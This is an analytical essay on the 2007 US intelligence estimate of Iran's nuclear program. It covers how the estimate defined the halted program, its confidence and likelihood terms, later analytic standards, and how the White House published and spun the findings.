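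Phillips argued that Iran had no civilian need to enrich uranium. Its one power reactor, at Bushehr, was still under construction, and Russia was to supply fuel for the reactor's entire life. Yet Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz and planned to install 54,000 in all. The former secretary of state Henry Kissinger rightly complained in *Misreading the Iran Report* that after the footnote the drafters kept referring to the halt of the weapons program without repeating the qualification. In judgment C, for instance, they wrote that Iran had resumed declared enrichment "despite the continued halt in the nuclear weapons program". A reader who had forgotten the footnote would think enrichment had nothing to do with weapons.

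Pillar made the same objection, though he rejected the accusation that the drafters wrote the estimate to prevent a war. He too regarded enrichment as the "pacing element", and said the drafters "certainly did not have to use the terminology in that way".

Some of the criticism went too far. Phillips claimed that the summary did not discuss Iran's decision to end its freeze on enrichment, but judgment C gives January 2006 as the month enrichment resumed. He also accused the agencies of accepting Iran's claim that its enrichment was purely civilian. But in judgment D they cited the civilian program as an example of continuing work that Iran could apply to nuclear weapons, and in a note on the estimate's scope they described Iran's uranium fuel cycle as "dual-use". The agencies did consider enrichment, but they excluded Iran's declared enrichment work from their definition of "nuclear weapons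 program", the term they used in the first sentence.

### The defense of the definition

McConnell argued that the drafters had tried hard to prevent a misreading. They put the footnote on the first page of the judgments "so everybody would see it". They also used a semicolon to join the statement about the halt to the warning that Iran was keeping its option open, so that nobody could quote a complete sentence about the halt alone. Newspapers still quoted only the part before the semicolon. Pillar guessed that the sentence took about 16 hours to negotiate.

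Fingar answered the charge of narrowness in an interview (Fingar and Bruno, *Fingar*). He said the full estimate dealt at length with centrifuges and missiles, and critics were judging it by a two-and-a-half-page summary: "you can't fit the whole book on the book jacket." He then restated the finding as he would have written it for the public. A country can't have a bomb without fissile material, and Iran was still working toward that. A weapon isn't much good without a way to deliver it, and Iran had a missile program. But a country also has to build a device and weaponize it, and "that's what's stopped."

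On this account the definition isolated the one part of Iran's effort that had changed. Separating weaponization from enrichment was also useful for a reason Fingar did not mention, because enrichment can have a civilian or a military purpose, while work on a warhead has no civilian explanation. Sharon Squassoni (2007) argued in *Understanding the NIE*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, that information about weaponization can confirm that a weapons program exists but is so hard to get that its absence proves little. By treating weaponization separately, the agencies could accuse Iran, with high confidence, of having worked on nuclear weapons under government direction. Christopher Bond, the Senate committee's senior Republican, thought this accusation was the real news.

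Judgment F also supports the definition. The agencies believed Iran would probably make its bomb uranium at covert sites, so there was some logic in counting covert enrichment as weapons work and leaving out the plant that inspectors were visiting. But the declared centrifuges could help Iran toward a bomb even if they never produced bomb uranium. Gary Samore of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spoke alongside Pillar, warned that the growth of the declared program probably made a small covert plant easier to hide, because Iran could divert equipment and materials to it.

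Both McConnell and Fingar eventually conceded that the findings should have been presented differently. McConnell said he would have put a small diagram at the front, showing the parts of a nuclear program and which had stopped. He called the halted part "probably the least significant". Fingar said the judgments would have stayed the same but the framing would have changed. The definition is easier to defend than the phrase the agencies attached it to. They could have written that Iran had halted its work on weapon design and probably its secret enrichment, which would have been at least as accurate and needed no footnote.

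### The dates for weapons-grade uranium

The dates in judgment C are estimates of when Iran would first be technically able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon if it chose to, not predictions that it would. Samore attributed the wide range of dates to uncertainty about Iran's centrifuges, an old and temperamental Pakistani design with many moving parts. At high speed, a small flaw could wreck a machine. Inspectors had found the 3,000 machines at Natanz running far below their designed output, and nobody could say exactly why or how quickly Iran's engineers would solve the problems.

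Samore estimated that even at full efficiency, those 3,000 machines would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, which he put at 20 to 25 kilograms, if they started with natural uranium, or at least a few months if they started with low-enriched uranium. During that time Iran would be exposed to pressure or attack. A plant with 50,000 machines could make that much in a few weeks or even days. He therefore thought that Iran might prefer to wait for the larger plant, and that being able to make enough uranium for a single weapon was not the same as having a credible option to build one.

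Samore regarded covert enrichment as an area of "great uncertainty". He believed that some foreign intelligence agencies would reject the American view that Iran had probably not resumed it. Inspectors still had questions about Iran's work on a more advanced centrifuge, which would have suited a hidden plant better. If Iran had such a plant, the dates in judgment C would be less reassuring, because outsiders could see the technical troubles at Natanz but not how well hidden machines were working.

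Readers also had trouble with these grades. Kissinger wrote that the agencies thought Iran might have enough uranium by the end of 2009 and, "with increasing confidence", between 2010 and 2015. The agencies had moderate confidence in both judgments, and only the likelihood increased, from "very unlikely" to "probably". McConnell left out "very" when he told the Senate that the 2009 date was "unlikely".

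### What changed between 2005 and 2007

The summary ends with a table of "key differences" from the May 2005 assessment. The first row sets the 2005 judgment that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons beside the 2007 judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. Both judgments were made with high confidence, and side by side they look like a reversal.

In 2005 the agencies judged what Iran wanted, and in 2007 they judged what it had done. Both judgments could be true, since a government determined to have a bomb can pause the warhead work while it enriches uranium. Samore thought this would be a clever policy, because it would help Iran present its program as peaceful and resist sanctions.

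Pillar called the comparison "apples and oranges". He said the agencies had made no judgment in 2005 about the status of secret weapon design because they lacked the information, so the table should have had an empty cell for 2005. He also objected that the drafters listed differences and left out similarities, above all the timetable. He believed that if they had opened by reaffirming that Iran would not be able to make a weapon before the early to middle part of the next decade, the halt would still have made headlines, but nobody would have talked of a major reversal.

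The timetable also differed slightly, although the dates barely moved. Goodman and Bowen noticed that in 2005 the agencies estimated when Iran was likely to make a weapon, but in 2007 only when it could produce the uranium for one. In 2007 the agencies also judged plutonium separately, with high confidence that Iran could not produce and reprocess enough of it for a weapon before about 2015.

The 2007 statement that corresponds to "determined" is much less conspicuous, coming at the end of a sentence about something else: "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons." The agencies had gone from high confidence about Iran's intentions to saying they did not know them. They added that the halt "suggests" that Iran was less determined than they had been judging since 2005. Pillar insisted that there had been no major reversal, while Fingar told his interviewer that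 he had no problem with the term "about-face". Pillar is right about the timetable and about the weapons work, on which there was no earlier judgment to reverse, but "about-face" is a fair description of the change on intentions.

The 2005 judgment was less firm than its opening suggested. After writing that Iran was determined, the agencies added that they did not consider it "immovable". Pillar thought the two halves nearly canceled out, and blamed a committee that had negotiated for hours over one sentence. In 2007 the agencies were less certain of Iran's intentions, but they did not say that Iran no longer wanted nuclear weapons. Squassoni observed that many people drew that conclusion from the high-confidence statement about the halt.

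The 2007 drafters were anxious to show that they had started afresh. They wrote in bold type in the scope note that the estimate "does not assume that Iran intends to acquire nuclear weapons." Pillar had never seen such a statement in an estimate; scope notes normally list what the analysts *do* assume. He read it as institutional defensiveness after years of accusations that analysts never questioned their own beliefs. The published table may have had the same purpose, since it made the change of mind as visible as possible.

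### Why Iran stopped

The agencies described Iran's motive in three ways. Near the start of judgment A, they had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program mainly because of growing international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work. At the end of the same judgment, they wrote that this was "probably" the main reason. In judgment E, they dropped both qualifiers and wrote that Iran's response to pressure "indicates" that it weighs costs and benefits. This in turn "suggests", they wrote, that some mixture of threats and opportunities "might" persuade Iran to extend the halt.

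The definitions in the box allow high confidence in a "probably", but a reader of the first version would not have known that a "probably" belonged there. Much of the policy message also depended on the motive. In a lecture quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009), Fingar said the estimate was meant to tell policymakers that time was short, but that they seemed to have an option other than force, such as diplomacy. That option would look much less promising if Iran had stopped for some other reason.

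Kissinger suggested that Iran's leaders might have stopped the weapons work because they concluded that restraint was necessary. American troops had already occupied Afghanistan, and the United States was acting against Iraq on the stated ground that Iraq possessed banned weapons. By the fall of 2005 the Americans were struggling in Iraq, the danger to Iran had receded, and Iran could return to enrichment under a civilian label. Kissinger suspected that Iran had adopted a slower and more dangerous version of its weapons program, with the warhead coming last, rather than giving the program up.

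He dated the halt to February 2003, before the invasion, while the agencies dated it to the fall. The later date also fits his theory, in some ways better, since by then Saddam Hussein had been overthrown and American troops were on Iran's western border. But the IAEA had also reported Iran's breaches by then and given it a deadline, so the agencies' date is consistent with both explanations.

Bolton, who had been under secretary of state for arms control in 2003, was more categorical. He wrote that the United States was then "nowhere near exerting any significant diplomatic pressure on Iran," and argued that only the invasion of Iraq could have moved Iran. Phillips agreed and cited Libya. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his weapons programs in December 2003 and reportedly told Italy's prime minister that he had feared an American attack.

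Goodman and Bowen describe a good deal of pressure on Iran that Bolton's account leaves out. During 2003 the United States lobbied the IAEA's board to find Iran in breach and refer it to the Security Council. The Europeans made a trade agreement conditional on a nuclear settlement when Iran's trade with the European Union was worth about $15 billion a year. Japan attached conditions to investment in Iranian oil, and Russia announced a year's delay at Bushehr. Inspectors were also getting closer to the military side of the nuclear program. In September they learned that Iranian scientists had irradiated bismuth, which produces polonium-210, a material with peaceful uses that can also help start the chain reaction in some bomb designs. In October Iran gave them a list of workshops that had made centrifuge parts, and most turned out to belong to military industrial organizations. A government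 with a secret warhead project would have had good reason to shut it down before the inspectors found it.

Goodman and Bowen think the invasion of Iraq could have affected Iran in two opposite ways. It made an American attack more believable, but it also removed Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and whose own nuclear ambitions had helped to prompt Iran's program in the 1980s. They read the agencies' phrase about international pressure as including military pressure. The wording does not easily support that reading, because the agencies wrote of pressure "resulting from exposure" of Iran's nuclear work, and the United States invaded Iraq for other reasons.

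These motives lead to different expectations about what Iran would do next. If Iran stopped because it feared American troops, it might resume once they were tied down elsewhere. If it stopped because its old enemy was gone, the halt might last without any pressure. And if it feared discovery, it might stay within the law or learn to hide better. The agencies' high confidence in one main cause therefore also had implications for Iran's future behavior, but nothing in the published text rules out the alternatives.

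In 2003 Iran also suspended enrichment and signed the Additional Protocol, steps the agencies attributed to the same pressure. Iran later reversed both, and Squassoni asked what that implied about its supposed vulnerability to influence. The pressure had not eased when Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006, since the IAEA's board had passed a resolution against Iran only four months earlier. One answer is that exposure threatens hidden work much more than declared work. Iran could publicly defend the centrifuges at Natanz as its right under the treaty, but it had no such defense for work on a warhead.

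## How readers understand "high confidence"

Because the estimate's opening sentence gave a confidence level but no likelihood, readers had to decide for themselves how probable the halt was.

### What readers had to guess

One reader could take "halted" to mean "almost certainly halted" and another "probably halted", and nothing in the text would show which was right. Under the percentages that the agencies adopted in 2015, "almost certainly" means at least 95 percent and "probably" means 55 to 80 percent.

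The drafters may have given no likelihood for the halt because it was in the past. They defined "unlikely" as a less than even chance "that an event will occur", which suits forecasts better than past events. But they could have given one, since they used likelihood words for past events elsewhere, such as when they wrote that Iran had "probably" imported some fissile material.

In everyday English, people who are highly confident of something think it very likely. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a commentary on the page of definitions in an American estimate, gives the example of a fan who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl. It argues that confidence can't have this meaning in an estimate that has a separate scale for likelihood. That is a good argument for readers who have seen the scale, but others will use the everyday meaning.

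The estimate's box of definitions also gave special meanings to words that few readers would think to look up. "Might" meant that the analysts could not assess the likelihood, usually because they lacked information. "We cannot rule out" meant that something was unlikely but serious enough to mention. So when the agencies wrote that threats and incentives "might" persuade Iran to extend the halt, they meant that they did not know how likely this was. They also wrote that they could not rule out that Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon from abroad, which sounds like a warning but by their definition meant that they thought it unlikely.

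Treverton distinguishes puzzles, which better information could answer, from mysteries, which depend on things like how a government will respond to pressure. Whether Iran had stopped its warhead work by 2003 was a puzzle, while how it intended to use its enrichment program was a mystery. Since a high confidence grade depends partly on how answerable the question is, analysts will tend to give their highest grades to puzzles, even when officials care more about the mystery.

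### Three kinds of confidence

Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College and Richard Zeckhauser of Harvard think "confidence" covers too many ideas to be useful as a single grade. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) begins by separating confidence from probability. A card from a shuffled deck has a one in two chance of being black and a one in thirteen chance of being an ace, but the reasoning behind both figures is equally sound. Conversely, an analyst might give a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning after a rigorous study of a close race, or because she knows nothing about it.

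They then divide confidence into three parts:

- **Reliability of available evidence** is how far a judgment depends on evidence about the case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely the plausible estimates of the probability differ.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further work, given the time and money available.

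All three describe what Friedman and Zeckhauser call second-order uncertainty, an analyst's uncertainty about which probability is the right one to give. But the three can differ for the same estimate. Climate scientists run detailed simulations and still reach different results, so their evidence can be reliable while the range of opinion stays wide. Any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, but it may be the best anyone will get in time to use it, because more study is unlikely to change it.

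In classical decision theory, an official who must act now needs only the probability. Responsiveness matters once the official can wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostage rescue is worth 1 if the hostages are in a compound and −3 if they aren't, and that analysts put the chance that they are there at 75 percent. The expected value of a raid is

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

If more surveillance would leave the estimate at 75 percent, waiting gains nothing. But waiting can help if surveillance is equally likely to move the estimate to 90 or 60 percent. At 90 percent, a raid is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. At 60 percent, it is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the commander would call it off and get 0. Waiting is then worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, provided nobody moves the hostages in the meantime. The analysts would report 75 percent today whether or not more surveillance would change the estimate.

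Reliability also matters because many people think a government needs concrete evidence before it harms anyone, however strong its suspicions. Also in 2007, Michael Hayden briefed President Bush on a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons program, but his analysts had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a warhead, so he gave the judgment only low confidence. Bush answered that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike. He also had time to wait, since the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon.

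An analyst can be almost sure of something yet have low confidence in the judgment, because general knowledge alone can make it very likely. A doctor, for example, can be almost sure before running any tests that a patient doesn't have a very rare disease. Hayden's briefing had nearly that form, and it made sense. In a paper completed in 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, called it "nonsensical" to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then give the judgment low confidence. Their example sounds absurd because invasions are rare, so general knowledge makes one unlikely.

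The search for Osama bin Laden illustrates the other two parts. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60 percent. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the mistake over Iraq had left him wary of circumstantial evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the decisive change between fall 2010 and spring 2011 was in responsiveness. The intelligence never became conclusive, but by spring officials had run out of practical ways to improve it, and each week of delay risked alerting the people in the compound.

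A reader of the Iran estimate could have used the same breakdown. If the press accounts of the intercepted notes and conversations are right, the evidence for the halt was fairly reliable. There was little disagreement about whether Iran had stopped some work, but more about whether it had stopped everything. Responsiveness to new intelligence is the hardest to judge. The agencies had held their 2005 view of Iran's intentions with high confidence, then dropped it within months of receiving new intelligence. When they used the same phrase in 2007, officials could not tell from it whether more intercepts could change the answer again.

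### The experiments with officials and lay people

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether national security professionals would use these distinctions if someone spelled them out. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 mid-career students at the National War College in Washington. Most were American military officers, but 32 percent came from civilian agencies and 12 percent were officers from other countries. The response rate was 88 percent.

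Each participant read about three proposed actions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in the compound at either 60 or 75 percent. They had either "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, disagreed either minimally or significantly, and either did or did not expect further investigation to change their assessment substantially. The researchers assigned these versions at random. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate whether officials should approve the action, whether they should gather more information first, and whether acting would be ethically problematic or hard to defend in public, with a separate rating for each question.

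Probability and each of the three parts of confidence had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. Probability, range of opinion and responsiveness had significant effects on approval of the action, while the effect of reliability fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06). As the theory predicts, responsiveness affected the wish to gather more information at least twice as much as it affected any other rating. The results gave only mixed support to the prediction that reliability and range of opinion would matter most for the ethical and political ratings.

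In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, made their own political forecasts. They had no special training and spent less than an hour a day on political news on average, yet they could consistently tell the three parts apart.

These results are encouraging, but they come from people who were given a clear description, which the estimate's readers didn't have. Participants in the hostage scenario learned separately about the evidence, the disagreement and the prospects for learning more, and never had to work out what "high confidence" meant. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that a survey can't reproduce the pressures of a real decision, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of how much such information would sway a president.

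Evidence about actual readers is less systematic. The National Intelligence University paper reports that senior officials' questions showed confusion when assessments put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. It does not report how many were confused or how badly. Several of the 2007 judgments did this, including the agencies' "moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in 2010–2015.

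### The rules from 2007 to 2026

Before 2002 the agencies seldom used explicit confidence levels. The Iraq estimate included them but did not explain them. In 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform law that required reviewers to check whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence". Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards that took effect in June 2007, analysts were to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it.

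But the directive did not define confidence. The National Intelligence Council's box defined it for the Council's own products, and other agencies wrote their own guidance. They mostly agreed on three levels, and all gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. "High confidence" could therefore mean different things at different agencies.

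After complaints from senior readers, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in 2013. The Council's products and material for the president's daily briefing now had to present likelihood and confidence in separate statements. A revision of the directive in January 2015, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, extended this rule to all the agencies. Analysts who use a confidence level "must not combine" it with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The revision also attached percentages to the likelihood words:

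| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

If the 2007 drafters had used these bands, the judgment that Iran was "very unlikely" to have enough highly enriched uranium by late 2009 would have meant a 5 to 20 percent chance.

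The opening sentence of the estimate would not break the rule against mixing the two scales, because it gives no likelihood. But under the 2015 directive, analysts should indicate both likelihood and confidence for major judgments, so a drafter today should add a second sentence. The result might read: "Iran very likely halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003. We have high confidence in this judgment because several independent sources support it." (Both the likelihood and the reason are invented.) Readers would still need to know what "high" means, because the directive still does not define the three levels. It lists things that confidence may be based on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analysts' understanding of the topic.

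The revision did not end the confusion. The Council hired a contractor to clarify what confidence levels meant, and several agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The National Intelligence University paper suggests that analysts choose "moderate" by default for most products, in which case the grade carries little information. It asks colleagues whether to improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

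The agencies have since made only technical changes to the directive. A 2022 set concerns the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, and a later set requires annual training in the standards. The percentages and the rule on separate sentences are unchanged. The 2026 version of the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of public directives, still dates this one to January 2015. Analysts must also follow the directive under new Defense Intelligence Agency guidance on judging an army's will to fight, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

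### Words or numbers

The dispute over percentages predates the Iran estimate by decades. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted national estimates, described its origin in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When a State Department official asked what odds this meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then informally polled the small group of colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

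Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that in the 1970s Samuel Wilson, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, asked why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. In a 1976 experiment, the agency used percentages for the likelihood of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources. The system separated likelihood from confidence more cleanly than the 2007 estimate did, but the agency dropped it. Treverton reports that Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified estimates and found only one that listed the possible outcomes together with a probability for each. That estimate, from 1990, gave four scenarios for the Soviet Union in the coming year.

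Analysts who use percentages can give a range, as the 2015 directive does, and make it as wide as their uncertainty requires. This answers the common objection that percentages suggest a precision analysts don't have, since nobody could defend 83 percent for the halt against 81. Vague words hide disagreement. Kent's colleagues thought they agreed until he asked for odds, and Obama learned how far his advisers differed on Abbottabad because they had given him figures. Some critics say that confidence levels also suggest false precision, and regard them as a statistical tool misapplied to judgments that no statistics support. "High" and "moderate" look like points on a measured scale, though nobody has specified what the scale measures.

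*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more open to gathering further information. This is evidence against another objection to numbers, that officials will treat them as firmer than they are and take more risks. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. Overconfidence therefore seems to be a greater danger among the people who produce the numbers than among those who read them.

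In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials tended to be overconfident, according to The Japan Times (2025). Agencies had not argued over these assessments for months, as they do with coordinated estimates, so the result doesn't show how far to discount a figure from the National Intelligence Council. It does show a practical advantage of using numbers. If events that analysts call 90 percent likely happen only 70 percent of the time, a reviewer can tell them so. Reviewers can't check "high confidence" this way because it doesn't commit analysts to any rate of success.

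Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes a way to give readers one number. Analysts would start from a base rate, meaning how often something happens in comparable cases, and move from it toward their own estimate only as far as their confidence justifies. In a simple version, if the base rate were 30 percent, the analysts' own estimate were 90 percent and their confidence justified going halfway, they would publish 60 percent. This would restrain overconfident analysts, but an official would no longer know whether 60 percent reflected strong evidence of a close call or weak evidence for a judgment of near certainty. Analysts would also have found it hard to agree on a base rate for the Iran estimate, since few governments have secretly stopped a weapons program while continuing to enrich uranium.

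The case for percentages is stronger for likelihood than for confidence. A percentage range would have shown readers how probable the agencies thought the halt was, which they needed to know and could not find out. To understand confidence, they needed information closer to what Friedman and Zeckhauser gave their participants: how good the evidence was, who disagreed, and what might change the answer.

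### Headline readers in 2007

The experiments are most relevant to people who had the full key judgments and a reason to study them. Kissinger and McConnell both misstated grades in the estimate, and a clearer format might have prevented that. Percentages would also have made it easier to see that the chance of a complete and continuing halt was lower than the chance of a halt.

Most people read the finding in a headline, without the definitions or the footnote. They misunderstood what Iran had stopped and whether the danger had passed, and a better scale of confidence would not have corrected either mistake. The sentence "Iran very likely halted its nuclear weapons program" leaves out enrichment, as the original did. Participants at the National War College, by contrast, received a short paragraph in which every piece of information mattered, and no newspaper chose which part they saw. An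 experiment closer to what happened in 2007 would give some people only the opening clause and others the whole first page, then ask both groups whether Iran could still be getting closer to a bomb.

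## Publication and political use in the United States

The heads of the intelligence agencies approved the secret estimate on Tuesday, 27 November 2007. The government published the estimate's key judgments almost word for word the following Monday.

### The decision to publish

McConnell's policy against publication was about a month old. In a memo of 24 October, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (2007), he told the agencies that key judgments "should not be declassified" and that nobody should draft them with release in mind. He alone could make an exception, after the board had approved the whole estimate. He feared that analysts who expected publication would "adopt less bold approaches". He also ruled that the risk of a leak did not justify releasing a text, as Shane Harris noted in Government Executive's *ADVICE+DISSENT*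 (2008). According to a timeline on emptywheel, he repeated on 13 November that the judgments on Iran would stay secret and said he would resign if anyone "cherry picked" the results.

Opponents of the administration already suspected a cover-up. On 9 November, the left-leaning American news site Common Dreams (2007) carried an accusation that the White House was withholding the judgments from the public to limit the damage from dissenting views.

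In Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell* (2009), McConnell recalled Bush telling him that the text was not consistent with Bush's own public statements. McConnell replied that it wasn't consistent with his either, and Bush said, "we have no choice". Treverton dates the decision to the weekend of 1 and 2 December, so Bush may have reacted at once and settled the matter a few days later.

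No one was eager to take responsibility for releasing the judgments. Hadley told reporters on Monday, 3 December, that the Director of National Intelligence had released them. Fingar later complained, in a lecture quoted in emptywheel's *Thomas Fingar on the Politics of NIE/NIAs* (2009), that the White House had ordered the release but "declined to take responsibility" for it. On 4 December Bush began to say that the text was public "because I wanted", then switched to "our administration believed". In his memoir he wrote that he had made the decision to release it.

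### The reasons they gave

In The White House's *Press Conference by the President* (2007), Bush said on 4 December that the findings were published so people would know the facts as the administration saw them. He said members of his administration had spoken very clearly about Iran's weapons program earlier that year, so the public should see that the assessment had changed. His memoir is more defensive. In the excerpt in Common Dreams' *How an Iran War Was Averted* (2016), he writes that the conclusion was "so stunning that I felt it would immediately leak to the press" and that he hoped to "shape the news stories with the facts".

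Cheney gave much the same account to Politico that week. In the White House transcript, *Interview of the Vice President* (2007), he called publication "the right call" and said that the judgments were unlikely to stay secret for long because "everything leaks". He also thought that, after the Iraq estimate, the administration had to be open about what it knew.

Hadley was more worried about Congress. He told Treverton that the 2005 judgment was already public, and that members who received the new estimate would compare the two and accuse the administration of withholding evidence. Fingar had not wanted the text released, but he came to accept a more principled argument for it, that the United States had spent years using its intelligence to persuade other governments to act against Iran and so had to tell them when that intelligence changed.

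These reasons are compatible, but McConnell had ruled out the fear of a leak as a reason in October. Treverton thinks Cheney was probably right about the leak. If the opening clause had appeared in a newspaper while the text was still secret, officials could not have quoted the rest of the page to correct it.

Another reason, which none of them stressed, was that Congress had asked for an unclassified summary when it demanded the estimate. The Federation of American Scientists pointed this out after the release. The administration had a weekend to prepare the summary, whereas the drafters would have had months if the Council had planned one from the beginning.

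### Why nobody rewrote the text

By the time Bush decided to publish, the agency heads had approved the wording, and Congress either had the classified version or was about to get it. Treverton dates the delivery to Saturday, but Hadley told reporters that the committees received it on Monday morning. McConnell said he was "trapped" because any change he made would look like manipulation. He returned the text with trivial edits, "happy changed to glad". Hadley felt he couldn't rewrite it either, because members of Congress would compare the two versions.

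They had good reason for this fear after the 2002 white paper on Iraq, which had left out the dissents.

Still, the danger was in changing the judgments, and the administration could have explained them without changing their wording. The published document already had several introductory pages on the Council, its procedures and its vocabulary. The administration could have added a page, clearly labeled as new, stating that Iran was still enriching uranium and that this work would largely determine how soon it could have a bomb. Members of Congress could have checked that page against the classified text. Officials instead gave the explanation at press briefings, where reporters could ignore it.

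### The briefings

McConnell was away on a long-planned trip. His deputy, Donald Kerr, briefed the press on Monday afternoon with Hayden, Fingar and Van Diepen. Fingar expected them to emphasize that the agencies were now more confident that Iran had run a secret weapons program and lied about it, and that the date by which Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb had not changed.

Hadley spoke next and called the estimate "good news" on balance, according to The White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2007). He changed the order of the judgments, putting Iran's covert program first and the halt second. He said that making weapons-grade material was the hardest part of building a bomb and that Iran was still enriching uranium. In his view, the finding showed that the administration was right to increase pressure while offering to negotiate.

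The first four questions were about how the government had been wrong. The fifth was about Bush's remark in October that people interested in "avoiding World War III" should want to keep Iran from learning how to make a nuclear weapon. The reporter asked why people shouldn't conclude that Bush was "hyping the threat". Others asked when Bush and Cheney had learned of the new intelligence, and whether Russia and China would now resist sanctions. No reporter mentioned enrichment, and only one asked what Iran's weapons program had consisted of. Hadley answered that question by reading out the footnote.

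Hadley made things worse by mistakenly saying that when Bush first heard about the new information, "he was basically told: stand down". When a reporter repeated the phrase, Hadley denied having meant it. Later he received a note and corrected himself again, explaining that nobody had asked Bush to change what he was saying about Iran. He could not give the date when Bush learned of the information, and HuffPost treated this as the main story of the briefing.

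### Which qualifications survived

That evening, PBS NewsHour's *Iran Halted Nuclear Arms Program in 2003, Report Finds* opened with a careful summary by the presenter, Gwen Ifill. She quoted the judgments directly and gave more detail than a headline could, but left out most of the qualifications.

| In the key judgments | In the broadcast's opening summary |
|---|---|
| High confidence in the halt | Missing, though Ifill mentioned the "high confidence" of 2005 |
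| Declared enrichment excluded from "nuclear weapons program" | Missing |
| The Energy Department and the Council less sure that the halt was complete | Missing |
| Moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted by mid-2007 | The date survived without the grade |
| Iran keeping the option of nuclear weapons open | Missing |
| Iran's present intentions unknown | Survived |
| International pressure as the main cause | Survived, but as the cause of the enrichment suspension only |
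| Enough uranium for a bomb probably in 2010–2015; the State Department's bureau doubted any date before 2013 | Probably no bomb before 2013, given as the agencies' common view |

The written summary on the program's web page was better in one respect, because it mentioned that Iran was still enriching uranium. Scoop's *White House Says Pressure On Iran Must Continue* also gave the mid-2007 judgment without its "moderate confidence". The next day, MPR News' *President Bush* (2007) opened with Bush's warning that Iran was still dangerous, then described the finding as a conclusion that Iran had "halted its development of a nuclear bomb". Reporters tended to drop the confidence levels but more often kept qualifications in ordinary English, such as "we do not know".

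Bush also left out the confidence levels. "We know they had a program," he said on 4 December. "We know the program is halted." The drafters had written in the estimate's box of definitions that their judgments were not "facts, proof, or knowledge". Bush also described the halt as continuing, although the agencies had only moderate confidence that it had lasted until mid-2007.

### Three uses of one finding

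Opponents of a war with Iran took the estimate as proof that the administration had exaggerated the threat. CNN opened its early-evening program on 4 December by reporting that the president's credibility was "under fire" (*President Bush Under Fire Over Iran*, 2007). An essayist on Common Dreams (2007) called it a miracle that an "honest" estimate had appeared. FPRI complained that Bush's critics had seized on the text as "proof positive" that the administration had deliberately overstated its case, as it had over Iraq.

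This charge is weak for most of the period, because Bush was repeating the agencies' official view until late November. Hadley pointed out that John Negroponte, McConnell's predecessor, had testified in January 2007 that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and that McConnell had told senators much the same in February.

The charge is harder to dismiss for the autumn. Bush said that McConnell told him in August that there was new information, but not what it was, and that he learned of the new finding only in the last week of November. Fingar recalled that the agencies warned some senior officials, weeks before finishing the estimate, that the judgment on weaponization might change. Both accounts can be true if nobody passed the warning on to Bush, though it is odd that a president would hear of important new intelligence on Iran and not ask what it was. In Bush's defense, his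 World War III remark was about the knowledge needed to make a weapon, and enrichment could still give Iran some of that knowledge.

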